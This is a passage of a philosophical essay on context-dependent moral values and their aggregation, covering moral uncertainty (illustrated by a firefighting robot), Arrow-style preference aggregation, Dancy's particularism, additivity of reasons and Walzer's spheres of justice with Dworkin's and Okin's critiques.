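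New options are among the factors Szabo and Modgil consider. In their example, people in a simulation judge that a self-driving car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall, probably killing its passenger, because it would otherwise kill three pedestrians. On a real road, the tunnel might be wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall instead, which could injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. Utilitarianism still favours the sharp swerve, but sacrificing the passenger now goes beyond what duty requires. Szabo and Modgil suggest giving the utilitarian verdict less credence in that case.

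Their main result is that such adjustments can violate the weak Pareto principle. Here, the principle means that if every theory ranks one action above another, the system should too. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The room on the left contains scarce insulin that may save many diabetics, and the room on the right an unconscious patient. The robot can reach only one room in time. It predicts that the blockade will last, although a more careful analysis would have shown that it is likely to end soon.

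The robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges every act by its consequences, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't. Because the robot calculates badly, it multiplies its credence by 0.1 wherever a theory depends on calculation. Only one evaluation escapes this. The two-level theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient. The robot then rescales the credences for each room so that they sum to 1:

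| | Credence, left room | Score, left room | Credence, right room | Score, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3, but the robot goes to the right.

Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a wide range of methods. Two conditions are enough. First, the context can turn the initial credences into any others. Second, whenever one theory scores an action higher than another theory scores its rival, some credences make that action win. In the example, the two-level theory gives the right room a score of 3, while act utilitarianism gives the left room only 1.

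They explain the reversal as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall but did better within departments. (In the actual figures for the six largest departments, women did better in four.) Suppose an easy department admits 80% of women and 75% of men, and a hard one admits 20% of women and 15% of men. If 80 of 100 women apply to the hard department and 80 of 100 men apply to the easy one, the university admits 32 women and 63 men, because most of the women applied where everyone's chances are low. In the same way, the robot judges the left room mostly by the theory that gives low scores, and the right room mostly by the theory that gives high ones.

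Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation isn't a problem and that it reveals the limits of aggregation methods that ignore context. The comparison explains how the reversal happens but doesn't show that the robot is right. The cause is also narrower than "context", because the reversal requires different credences for different actions. If the robot used the same credences for both rooms, the left room would win by exactly 1, whatever those credences were. A normative context has one set of weights per person for all its actions, so changing the values or weights from one context to another can't produce this result.

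The robot could represent its doubts more simply by lowering the left room's scores and leaving the credences alone. Both theories prefer the left room because of the same prediction about the blockade, so their agreement is only as reliable as that prediction. But because their evaluations of the left room are equally unreliable, rescaling returns the credences to 0.6 and 0.4, and the room still scores 2.2, as if the robot had trusted both evaluations completely. If the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the blockade will end and the insulin won't be needed, it could instead halve the left room's scores to 0.5 and 2. The left room then gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1, and the right room gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The robot still saves the patient, but it no longer overrules a unanimous preference, because the two-level theory now prefers the right room.

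### Society's ranking and the menu

Economists usually require that a society's ranking of two options not depend on what else is available. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, trace this requirement to Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no rule for combining preferences can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They keep stronger versions of the conditions that society be rational, respect unanimous preferences and treat people equally, but relax one of two restrictions on what information society may use. The first, menu independence, means that the ranking of two options can't change when others leave the menu. The second, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, means that society can't consider people's preferences about options that aren't on the menu.

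Relaxing menu independence gives a rule that rates each person's satisfaction on a scale from 0 for their worst option on the menu to 1 for their best, then adds up the ratings. Relaxing the other condition gives the same rule, except that the scale covers every possible option, available or not. Peitler and Schlag prove that each is the only rule to satisfy its conditions, as long as there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people.

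An example from Pearce shows how much the scale matters. With option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. With option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If the menu contains only x and y, and the scale is based only on the menu, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other 0. So x wins by 4 to 1, and a child dies for the sake of four toys. Now add four options, in each of which a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. On the new scale, losing a toy is trivial compared with dying, so y scores nearly 1 for every child and nearly 5 in total, while x still scores 4. Society's ranking of x and y has reversed, although no child's preferences have changed. The rule with the wider scale chooses y in both cases, because its scale always includes the possibility of death.

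Peitler and Schlag also require that adding an option not change the ranking of the others if everyone finds the new option no better than the best of them and no worse than the worst. They use Sen's guest to motivate relaxing menu independence, but this requirement seems to exclude the guest. A second apple is about as good as the first, so it doesn't extend anyone's range between the worst option and the best. To represent the guest, one would have to treat taking an apple as a different option when it leaves one for somebody else.

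The menu rule doesn't prevent cycles either. With two options, it counts how many people prefer each, so it can cycle just as majority voting on gun laws can, although its ranking within any one menu is always consistent. Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu rule for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve. They recommend the wider scale for public policy, because governments often decide on one proposal at a time and should be consistent from one decision to the next.

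They warn that if planners can tailor the context to each application, they can justify almost any choice. The robot's adjustments illustrate the danger, since one condition of Szabo and Modgil's theorem is that for any set of credences, some context will produce them. Normative contexts have the same weakness. For example, an official who wants to discourage driving could leave freedom off the list of values and call the result a different context.

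### Describing the action differently

A quick way to keep relevance fixed is to say that the guest faces a different action, "taking the last apple", when one apple is left, rather than that politeness becomes relevant. This action isn't available when there are two apples, so the guest never reverses a preference. Dividing actions removes inconsistencies much as splitting labels removed disagreements by dividing values.

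It works for Maurice too. Staying at home when the alternative is Rome isn't cowardly, so it might score 0 for courage instead of −1. With the same equal weights as before, the four options have a consistent order:

| | Enjoyment | Safety | Courage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, when the alternative is Rome | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Rome | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mountains | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
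| Home, when he could go to the mountains | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.03 |

Maurice makes the same three choices as before, with fixed values, fixed weights and no cycle.

This trick is too permissive. Dietrich and List show that if every option's description includes its whole context, no option ever appears twice, and one can construct a consistent ranking for any choices. Such a ranking explains nothing, because it only restates the choices, and it can't be wrong. William's greed when he smells chocolate would be as consistent as Pauline's manners, since he could say that he prefers "a large banana near chocolate". They add that we lose an intelligible sense in which a slice of cake is the same slice whether or not there is a larger one beside it.

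Broome's answer in *Weighing Goods* is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice can therefore separate the two ways of staying at home if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer one of them. If it isn't, he must treat them as the same, and his preferences are irrational. Similarly, Pauline may distinguish the last apple from other apples, because leaving nothing for anyone else is a reason not to take it, but William may not distinguish bananas by the smell in the room.

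This seems the right kind of limit, but it means that consistency is no longer a neutral test. One first has to decide which differences are good reasons, and people who disagree about ethics will disagree about that. Temkin could use the same principle to defend any comparison he considers morally relevant. Dietrich and List face the same problem when they exclude far-fetched properties, such as being a particular option in a particular context, from the ones that might matter. In both cases the test still depends on something outside the choices, which was Sen's original point.

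The dissertation's definition needs a limit of this kind because every new list of actions comes with new judgement functions, so nothing connects the score for taking an apple from a basket of two with the score for taking the last one. This makes the definition as permissive as unlimited redescription. The notation in the workshop paper by Abia and colleagues at least lets one compare the two scores, apply Broome's principle and ask what reason there is for the difference.

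## The sadist's pleasure: when a value stops counting in favour

Whether the dinner guest should take an apple depended on what else was in the basket. A value's bearing on an act can also depend on facts unrelated to the other options. Somebody's enjoyment of an act usually counts in its favour. But a sadist's enjoyment of another person's pain seems to count for nothing, or even to make the act worse.

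The philosopher Jonathan Dancy gives a milder example in *Moral Reasons* (1993). Little Joe squashes worms for fun in the rain, and Dancy thinks Joe's pleasure is a reason against doing it. If so, the same value can count for an act in one context and against it in another. Residents of a city who agree on what pleasure implies in one context then can't assume that their agreement carries over to the next.

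### Holism and particularism

According to Dancy's holism about reasons, a consideration that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason, or a reason against, in another. A course handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), collects more of his examples. Satan suffers whenever anybody does the right thing, but his pain is no reason to stop. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. You normally have a reason to keep a promise, but not if somebody forced you to make it.

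Holism requires distinguishing reasons from background conditions. In the last example, the promise is the reason. Dancy calls the absence of force an enabler, and force would be a disabler. Other conditions make a reason stronger or weaker. For example, your reason to help someone in trouble may be stronger if you are the only other person around.

Dancy argues from holism to particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of moral principles. His later work relies less on examples and more on an analogy with other kinds of reasons. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, a metaphor can be telling in one place and trite in another. Dancy finds it incredible that moral reasons should work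 differently. The analogy is less secure than he suggests, though, because many epistemologists would deny that the red appearance was the whole reason for the belief in the first place.

### Ross and Hare

Dancy's main targets are W. D. Ross and R. M. Hare. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, describes prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and showing gratitude. Such a duty always counts in favour of an act, though a stronger duty may outweigh it. Suppose you promised to meet a friend but have to take someone to hospital instead. You do the right thing by going to the hospital, but your promise still counted against going. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Ross believed in general principles about prima facie duties but not about what one should do overall.

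Abia Alonso cites Ross for the idea that values are context-dependent. Ross does hold that the situation determines which duties apply and which is strongest, but he doesn't think it changes whether a value counts for or against an action.

One could treat Joe's pleasure in the same way, as counting in favour of squashing the worms but being outweighed by the harm to them. This requires the premise that all pleasures are good in some way, which Stuart Rachels (1998) defends in *Hedonic Value*. Ross did not accept that premise. In *The Right and the Good*, he made exceptions for undeserved pleasures and for pleasures that express a bad disposition. Because these exceptions are part of his account of what is good, his duty to promote the good can still always count in favour of an act that fulfils it.

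We can tell whether a reason is outweighed or reversed by varying the pleasure while keeping the harm the same. Suppose two children each squash ten worms, one with delight and the other out of boredom. The delighted child's act is slightly better if pleasure always counts in favour, but worse if Dancy is right. Many people will agree with Dancy, but a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain can reply that the delight reveals something bad about the child, which people may mistake for something bad about the act.

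Hare's demand, known as universalisability, is that anyone who judges two acts differently must be able to point to a difference in their universal features, meaning features describable without mentioning particular individuals. Joe therefore can't defend himself by saying that he is Joe. Dancy thought Hare was committed to the stronger claim that a reason in one context must count the same way in every other, but other philosophers dispute this reading. The weaker demand is compatible with holism. Squashing worms and splashing in puddles differ in a universal feature, since only the first is fun because it harms something.

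Hare didn't think that people should always start from principles either. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, quote his view that wise people think deeply about a particular problem and then "crystallize" the answer into a form they can use again. Dancy could accept thinking deeply about the particular problem, but he would object to trusting the answer in the next case.

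### Principles that state their own conditions

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that holism doesn't support particularism, because a principle can specify when a reason changes. For example, the principle might be that pleasure counts in favour of an act unless the pleasure is malicious. Pleasure would then count in some cases and not others, as holism predicts, but according to a rule. They read Kant as holding a similar view, that advancing someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when it is consistent with the categorical imperative, his supreme moral principle, and otherwise doesn't count at all.

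Dancy replies that if holism is true, such principles could be true only as "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a non-malicious pleasure, the principle is no more an accident than the fact that water is H₂O. This shows that holism is compatible with principles, but not that any particular principle is true.

A related reply is that Dancy describes only part of each reason. On this view, the full reason to keep a promise is that you made it freely, and that always counts in favour of keeping it. Dancy objects that this confuses a reason with the conditions that enable it. He also argues that adding conditions may expand the description until it includes nearly everything about the act, making it useless for deciding what to do. Even if the description stopped growing, nothing guaranteed that it would.

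The handout responds that it's hard to think of more than three or four conditions for any of Dancy's cases. The rule about malicious pleasure does need a few more, such as consent, since boxing fans enjoy punches that both boxers agreed to risk, and fiction, since readers enjoy the downfall of a fictional villain. But it isn't obvious that there are hundreds. Dancy's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a short principle must exist than against the hope of finding one.

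In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) adds that Dancy's examples don't involve ultimate reasons. A stolen book, for instance, matters only because of something more basic, such as ownership. Crisp also thinks some principles are hard to deny, including that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. Dancy's later position allows for this. He writes that if there are invariant reasons, they are invariant because of their content and not because they are reasons. But the more invariant reasons he allows, the closer his view comes to generalism, the view that morality depends on principles.

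Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) base an argument for generalism on how people learn moral words. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts wrong, then applies the word to new acts much as the adults would. If wrong acts had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, the child would have no pattern to learn.

Dancy describes a morally competent person as having a "contentless ability" to recognise what matters when it matters. Other particularists, following John McDowell, suggest that acts of one moral kind may have no common shape in non-moral terms. Cruel acts, for example, might look like a random collection to anyone who didn't already understand why cruelty matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the learning argument depends on defining moral terms in non-moral ones, which particularists reject from the start.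 Generalists can reply that people often just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules they couldn't state.

Learning seems to require some regularity, but the regularity may be too complicated for anyone to write down. According to a review of Dancy's 2004 book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dancy also denies that people need principles to rely on each other. He thinks we can trust most people to do what is right, just as we trust them to act sensibly without first agreeing on principles of rationality.

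### Three ways to score Joe's pleasure

Suppose Joe likes stamping on the garden path. The path is empty on dry days, but when it rains there are worms on it, and his pleasure comes from squashing them. In a normative context, one could represent this case by changing the weight on pleasure, changing its interpretation, or using a single function for all contexts. Joe's pleasure is 0.6 either way, but stamping scores −0.8 for kindness in the rain and 0 on a dry path. With weights of 0.6 on pleasure and 0.4 on kindness, stamping on a dry path gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

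In the rain, Joe can also splash in the puddles, which he enjoys equally and which harms nothing. The overall judgements are then:

| | Stamping on worms | Splashing in puddles |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure keeps its weight and score | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Pleasure loses all its weight to kindness | −0.80 | 0 |
| Pleasure scores −0.3 for stamping on worms | −0.50 | 0.36 |

Changing the weight of pleasure works badly because a weight applies to every action in the context, so the harmless fun of splashing stops counting along with the malicious fun of stamping. Weights also can't be negative, so changing them can make pleasure count for nothing but can't make it count against an act.

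Changing the interpretation affects only the act in question, and it makes the verdict on that act much firmer. If Joe's pleasure keeps its score of 0.6, anyone who gives pleasure a weight above 4/7, or about 0.57, will approve of squashing the worms. If it scores −0.3, both values count against the act and no weights can produce approval. When a group shares an interpretation, the sign of one score can therefore settle the verdict even if members weight the values differently.

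The drawback, as with the apples, is that nothing in the dissertation's definition connects the scores for the dry day and the wet day. The workshop paper's notation can connect them with a rule:

v(a, c) = q(a, c) × m(a, c)

Here q is the amount of pleasure that act a gives in context c, and m is 1 if the pleasure is innocent and −0.5 if it is pleasure in harm. On the dry path the score is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and on the wet path it is 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3. A generalist like McKeever or Ridge has no reason to object, because the same rule determines the score in every context.

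Atkinson and Bench-Capon built a similar function into a computer model. In their example, Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin and will die unless he breaks into Carla's house and takes hers. If Carla has money, she can replace it in time, but if neither of them has money, she will die. The model's valuation function takes the state before a step, the state after it and a value, and returns whether the step promotes the value, demotes it or does neither. The program uses the same function whether or not taking the insulin leads to a loss of life.

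However, the notation alone doesn't refute Dancy, because a function can be an endless, patternless list with a separate score for every act in every context. Most generalists and particularists accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way, which is enough for such a list to exist. They disagree about whether anyone could replace the list with a finite rule.

A particularist could readily accept the dissertation's definition. People can score the few actions in one context by judging each carefully, without any rule that covers other contexts. But then the scores provide no guidance in a new context. A city that wants an AI system to act in situations nobody has scored needs at least a learnable pattern.

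### The circumstances and the judge

Context-dependence can look like relativism, the view that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the standards of whoever makes it. The function v(a, c) shows the difference. Joe, his mother and a passing stranger would all use the same function and get −0.3. A relativist needs another input, k, for the person judging:

v_k(a, c)

Joe's score for his own pleasure might then be 0.6 and his mother's −0.3, with neither of them mistaken.

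Dependence on circumstances is easy to confuse with dependence on the judge, because facts about people can also be circumstances. What Joe enjoys is part of the context, and it affects the score no matter who is judging. To tell the two kinds of dependence apart, one can change only the judge and keep everything else the same, including the act and Joe's state of mind. If the correct score changes, it is relative to the judge.

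Someone who thinks pleasure matters only on dry days is a relativist in Dietrich and List's sense, because what matters varies with the context. That person need not be a relativist in the ordinary sense, and Dancy is not one in that sense either, since he thinks Joe's pleasure really is a reason against squashing worms.

People's having different scores also doesn't show that relativism is true. When Lera-Leri and colleagues give each participant a separate set of judgement functions, the functions record what participants think, and some participants may be wrong. Differences in weights don't establish relativism either. In *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, Wedgwood distinguishes two views. On one, the situation fixes a single correct set of weights. On the other, it rules out some weights but leaves a range of equally reasonable ones, so a saintly person may give morality far more weight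 compared with self-interest than most people do, and both may be reasonable. Even the second view isn't full relativism, since some judgements of importance are incorrect whoever makes them.

A generalist who wants to avoid relativism must keep the judge's own standards out of the description of the context c, whether the judge is a person or a society. If that description could include what the judge approves of, v(a, c) would amount to v_k(a, c).

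### Adding and multiplying

The rule for Joe's pleasure multiplies two factors rather than adding them. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) attacks the assumption that morally relevant factors always add up. He criticises a popular kind of argument in which a philosopher compares two cases that differ in only one respect. In James Rachels's example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who planned to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

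Kagan points out that this method works only if killing makes the same difference in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports two of his objections. One could find another equally well-matched pair of cases in which the killing seems far worse, and the same method would then prove the opposite. He also asks why the factors should combine by addition rather than, say, multiplication.

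Joe's rule shows what multiplication changes:

| | A little pleasure (0.2) | A lot of pleasure (0.6) | Effect of the extra pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent (× 1) | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Malicious (× −0.5) | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Extra pleasure raises the score when the pleasure is innocent and lowers it when the pleasure is malicious. The score therefore can't be a sum of one contribution from the amount of pleasure and another from its innocence or malice, because extra pleasure would then have the same effect in both rows. A philosopher who compared pleasures within only one row would conclude that pleasure counts in favour or against, depending on the row.

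Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, proves similar results about duties that depend on two facts. In one of his examples, a bomb explodes only if two switches are in opposite positions. Both are up, and two villains, each unaware of the other, plan to flip one switch each. We should panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards. Let w1 and w2 be the weights of their successes, with each success counted as 1 and each failure as −1. Panicking requires w1 − w2 ≥ 0 when only the first succeeds and w2 − w1 ≥ 0 when only the second does. Staying calm requires w1 + w2 < 0 when both succeed and −w1 − w2 < 0 when neither does, and these last two conditions contradict each other.

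Keeling thinks a defender of addition can explain this case away, because the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode. His main objection concerns simpler cases. Sometimes either of two facts is enough to make an act right, and sometimes both are necessary. If two facts have equal weight and only one holds, the total is 0. If a total of 0 is enough to make the act right, either fact is always enough, and if it isn't, both are always necessary. If the weights are unequal, the heavier fact alone determines whether the act is right. So, whatever the rule for ties, the model can't represent both kinds of case.

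These objections don't directly affect a normative context, because its weighted sum adds values, not facts. One can calculate v(a, c) from the facts with any formula, including multiplication, before adding it to the other scores. The objections would matter if the values themselves interacted.

### Wedgwood's defence of the sum

Wedgwood defends addition on this basis. He argues that reasons for an act are facts that make it better in some respect, and that we should add up those respects, which he calls values. In an example from John Horty, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. The combined weight is then not the sum of the two weights. On Wedgwood's account it doesn't need to be, because both facts bear on a single value, how unpleasant the run would be. The run might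 score −0.6 on that value in heat, −0.5 in rain and −0.2 in both.

He then derives the weighted sum from premises about values, adapting a theorem about combining people's welfare that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. One premise is that uncertain prospects can be scored, both on each value and overall, by averaging over what might happen, using the same probabilities throughout. The others are Pareto principles applied to values instead of people. If two acts are equally good on every relevant value, there is equally strong reason for each. If one is at least as good on all of them and better on some, there is more reason for it.

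The following example shows why a product fails. You are writing a reference for a friend and will toss a coin to decide what kind of letter to send. Honesty and kindness each score 1 or 0:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected sum, equal weights | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | Honest, unkind (1, 0) | Kind, dishonest (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second plan | Honest and kind (1, 1) | Neither (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

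Both plans give honesty a 50% chance of scoring 1, and both give kindness the same chance. By the first Pareto principle, there is equally strong reason for each plan. Summing the scores gives the same result, but multiplying them favours the second plan.

Someone who thinks honesty is worth little without kindness will reject the principle here, and Wedgwood doesn't claim to have fully defended it. Such a person could still use a weighted sum by adding a third value, such as tact, that scores 1 only when a letter is both honest and kind. The two plans would then differ on tact, and the principle would no longer require a tie. Schwarz recommends this approach in general. In his example, a vicious person's happiness seems to make things worse, contrary to addition. He explains this by adding another value, people getting what they deserve. He treats addition as a constraint on how to describe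 values, not as a hypothesis that examples could refute. That is a sensible way to organise a list of values, but it means that the success of a weighted sum is no evidence that values don't interact.

Wedgwood also argues that his theorem leaves room for holism at three levels, which correspond to parts of a normative context:

| What may vary | Part of a normative context | Example |
|---|---|---|
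| How the facts determine how good an act is on one value | The scores | Not keeping a promise may not count as infidelity if somebody forced you to make it |
| Which values provide reasons | The list of values | Family loyalty may count for nothing when you award government contracts |
| How much each value matters | The weights | Adding a third value may change which of the other two prevails |

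He doesn't claim that all these things happen, only that the values could still be added up if they did. This is partly because adding them up requires so little. If the scores, the list and the weights can all change from one context to the next, addition only limits how we compare acts within a single context.

Dancy would still resist, because he thinks no finite formula, additive or otherwise, determines how reasons combine. Selim Berker (2007) objects that this leaves particularists unable to explain what it means for something to count in favour of an act. If Joe's pleasure counts against squashing the worms, it should make some predictable difference to whether he ought to do it. Particularists could accept a formula, but Berker argues that this would commit them to many exceptionless principles.

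Wedgwood's approach adds the practical requirement that no value on the list should depend on another, since otherwise the same consideration would count twice. Joe's score of −0.50 could break this rule. If stamping scores −0.8 for kindness partly because Joe enjoys the harm, and his pleasure scores −0.3 for the same reason, the total counts his malice twice. To avoid this, kindness could cover only the harm to the worms, or pleasure could keep its score of 0.6 and the malice could count only under kindness.

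## Medical care: whose shared interpretation defines a context?

Anyone who applies the rule for Joe's pleasure gets the same score, but somebody has to write the rule. The political philosopher Michael Walzer thinks the members of a society have, in effect, already written the rules for the goods they share. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argues that each good has a meaning for the people who make and use it, and that this meaning determines how they should distribute it. The book gives a full argument for basing contexts on shared interpretations, and medical care is one of its best-known examples.

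### Need as the meaning of medical care

Walzer opposes theories, such as Rawls's, that apply one set of principles to every good. He thinks that in our society punishment should go to those who deserve it, university places to the talented and medical care to the sick. Each good belongs to a sphere with its own principle, and injustice arises when people use success in one sphere to gain success in another. For example, George Pullman, who made railway carriages, built a town around his factory and tried to own his workers' lives as he owned his machines. Under what Walzer calls complex equality, the spheres stay separate, so one person can have a yacht and another a high office without either dominating the other.

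Walzer's argument about medical care, as Reiner (2025) explains in *Walzer and Justice*, starts from the claim that modern people value health and long life more than people did when few lived long and most expected an afterlife. Few of us would choose a short, glorious life over a long, obscure one, as Achilles did. Americans have acted on this commitment by spending public money on medical research and on care for the old and the poor through Medicare and Medicaid. Walzer concludes that as long as public money supports medicine, its services "must be equally available to all citizens", and that this overrides a doctor's freedom to sell to whoever pays most. According to *Defining the medical sphere*, he thinks Americans have been committed to something like Britain's National Health Service all along.

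The conclusion depends on the society, since one that spent its common wealth on curing souls might leave medicine to the market without injustice. The principle of need also doesn't determine how much care people should get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care* notes that arguably no society can meet every health need. Walzer grants, in a passage quoted in merjet46's blog post *Spheres of Justice 5* (2019), that people have to set priorities among needs by political choice.

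Walzer's claim is stronger than the shared-interpretation assumption. Suppose a hospital sells its few available appointments to the highest bidders, and everyone agrees that this scores −0.9 for need and 0.6 for economic freedom. Someone who gives need a weight of 0.7 and economic freedom 0.3 judges the sale at −0.45, while someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 judges it at 0.30. In a normative context, these two people share an interpretation and differ only in their weights, but on Walzer's account the second person has misunderstood what medical care is.

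A weighted sum lets gains on one value make up for losses on another, so keeping money out of the sphere would mean leaving economic freedom off the list of values. The calculation would then omit most of the second person's concern, as it did for the planner in the commuting example.

### Dworkin's objection and Walzer's reply

Ronald Dworkin, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1983, argued that Americans debate medical care because they have no shared understanding of how to distribute it. The government pays for some people's treatment, but the rich buy much better care than the poor receive, and Dworkin asked why this inequality shouldn't also count towards what medicine means in America. Even people who agree that everyone should get some care disagree about whether it includes elective surgery or heart transplants.

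Walzer wrote that when people disagree about the meaning of a good, justice requires a society to be "faithful to the disagreements", if necessary by providing "alternative distributions". Dworkin found this mysterious and suggested it might mean free care for the poor in some cities and none in others. He also objected that if justice only means following shared understandings, people who don't share any can't be arguing about justice.

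Dworkin also suspected a hidden premise, that spheres come as fixed packages which a society must accept whole. Without that premise, a society could decide that the poor must have some care without deciding that they must have everything the rich can buy. He thought a good argument for a national health service might show that a rich society with no public care is even more unjust than one with too little. Walzer can't say this, since he allows that the society with no public care might be just.

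Finding a shared meaning wouldn't have satisfied Dworkin either. He wrote that justice is "our critic not our mirror", meaning that people can always ask whether a settled practice is fair. He saw this habit of questioning as one of their traditions too.

In a letter that July, Walzer distinguished disagreements within a tradition from disagreements between traditions. Within a tradition, people interpret a common meaning in different ways or dispute where one good ends and another begins. The two sides in the debate over affirmative action, for example, both accept that jobs have something to do with talent. Radically different traditions may have no common meaning, in which case different cities might indeed need different medical systems. Such groups may have to negotiate a compromise if they live side by side.

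Walzer denied that spheres are fixed in advance. He thought they had to be found by studying a society and interpreting the findings, and that some goods may turn out to have mixed principles. He had considered a mixed principle for American medicine but rejected it because of what medical care means to Americans. His model of interpretation was Dworkin's own imaginary judge, Hercules, who decides hard cases by working out the political morality behind a community's laws.

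Dworkin answered that Hercules was no help to Walzer. The American record in medicine supports at least three readings:

| Reading of the record | What Americans should then do |
|---|---|
| Medicine belongs to the market, with some mistaken exceptions | End the public programmes |
| Medicine belongs to the sphere of need, with some lapses in favour of the rich | Give everyone equal care |
| Medicine belongs to the market, with exactly the exceptions already made | Keep the present balance |

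When several readings fit the record, Hercules picks the one closest to what abstract justice requires. Walzer can't do that without admitting a standard of justice independent of what a society thinks. Linda Mullenix similarly objected in *The Limits of Complex Equality* (1984) that Walzer's appeal to shared meanings gives no clear method for resolving conflict.

Walzer is right that people can disagree and still share a meaning, as the three commuters did. But Dworkin raised a stronger objection, that people who share a tradition at one level of abstraction often divide at a more concrete one. Most Americans may agree that medicine is for keeping people alive and well, but that agreement doesn't supply the score a context needs for each particular policy. Similarly, the two colleagues' general support for fairness didn't settle how to divide their bonus.

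The formal definition can accommodate some of this disagreement. It could represent the three readings as three sets of weights on need and economic freedom, with each policy's scores the same in all three, and a city could combine the weights at p = 2. The result would probably be a mixture of public and private care. Dworkin would ask why anyone should think this mixture is just. He warned that a political theory based on convention ends up "reflecting a community's consensus and division back upon itself", which is largely what averaging the weights does.

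### A meaning that everyone has learned

Joshua Cohen (1986), reviewing *Spheres of Justice*, turned the worry about mirrors into a dilemma. If we infer a society's values from its present practices, we can't use those values to criticise the practices. If we identify the values in some other way, it is unclear what evidence shows that they are the society's values. In medicine, inferring the values from practice means counting the private clinics as part of that practice, so the clinics can't violate the values. If we leave the clinics out, we need a reason to think they don't express what Americans value.

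Walzer replies to such charges that critics often find their principles inside a society. When they complain that offices are for sale, or that punishment falls on the poor instead of the guilty, their audience already accepts that this is wrong. Reiner defends the argument about medicine in the same way. The argument relies on a widespread commitment to long life, and it escapes the first half of Cohen's dilemma because one can establish that commitment without looking at who gets treatment. Reiner says an opponent must show either that people lack this commitment or that it is compatible with selling medical care. The second doesn't seem very hard to show. Someone who badly wants a long life may believe that competition between hospitals improves treatment, and whether they are right depends on economics, not on the meaning of medicine.

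Susan Moller Okin, a political theorist who had written her dissertation with Walzer, objected that the meanings may come from whoever holds power. Walzer recounts their argument in *Feminism and Me*. Okin pointed out that the accepted meanings of education, professional work and political office had excluded women or confined them to helping men. He replied that such meanings weren't shared, since women presumably didn't accept them, and that a critic could draw on what women thought instead. Okin answered that this underestimated patriarchy, because when religion, literature, politics and common sense all support the same hierarchy, women may accept it too, and dissenting ideas have little chance to develop. She concluded that criticism must begin from a universal principle of equality.

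Walzer later conceded that he had missed the "tough realism" of her account. He still doubts that liberation can come only from outside, because feminists are changing religious traditions from within. Following the Marxist thinker Antonio Gramsci, he adds that a ruling culture has to be presented as serving everyone, which lets its opponents demand that it do so. Martin Luther King made this kind of demand when he quoted the Declaration of Independence.

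Okin's objection matters for the formal definition because domination can make the data fit it better. Suppose a health service measures need by how many days of paid work an illness costs. A homemaker with a bad back then scores close to zero, however much pain they are in. If homemakers have learned to think of their pain as unimportant, they will give the same scores as everyone else. The covariance between weights and interpretations will be zero, and a common grounding will reproduce everyone's answers. Nobody will suggest splitting the label, because nobody can see a second meaning.

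A survey of scores alone could not reveal this. A researcher might learn more by asking homemakers about the pain before mentioning need, or by looking at who wrote the measure and who benefits from it. Neither would prove domination, because people can also learn a sound interpretation from the powerful. But if homemakers came to reject the measure, the city would no longer have a shared interpretation to include in its context. Okin thought only a standard independent of both sides could settle such a dispute.

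### Privacy and the purposes of a context

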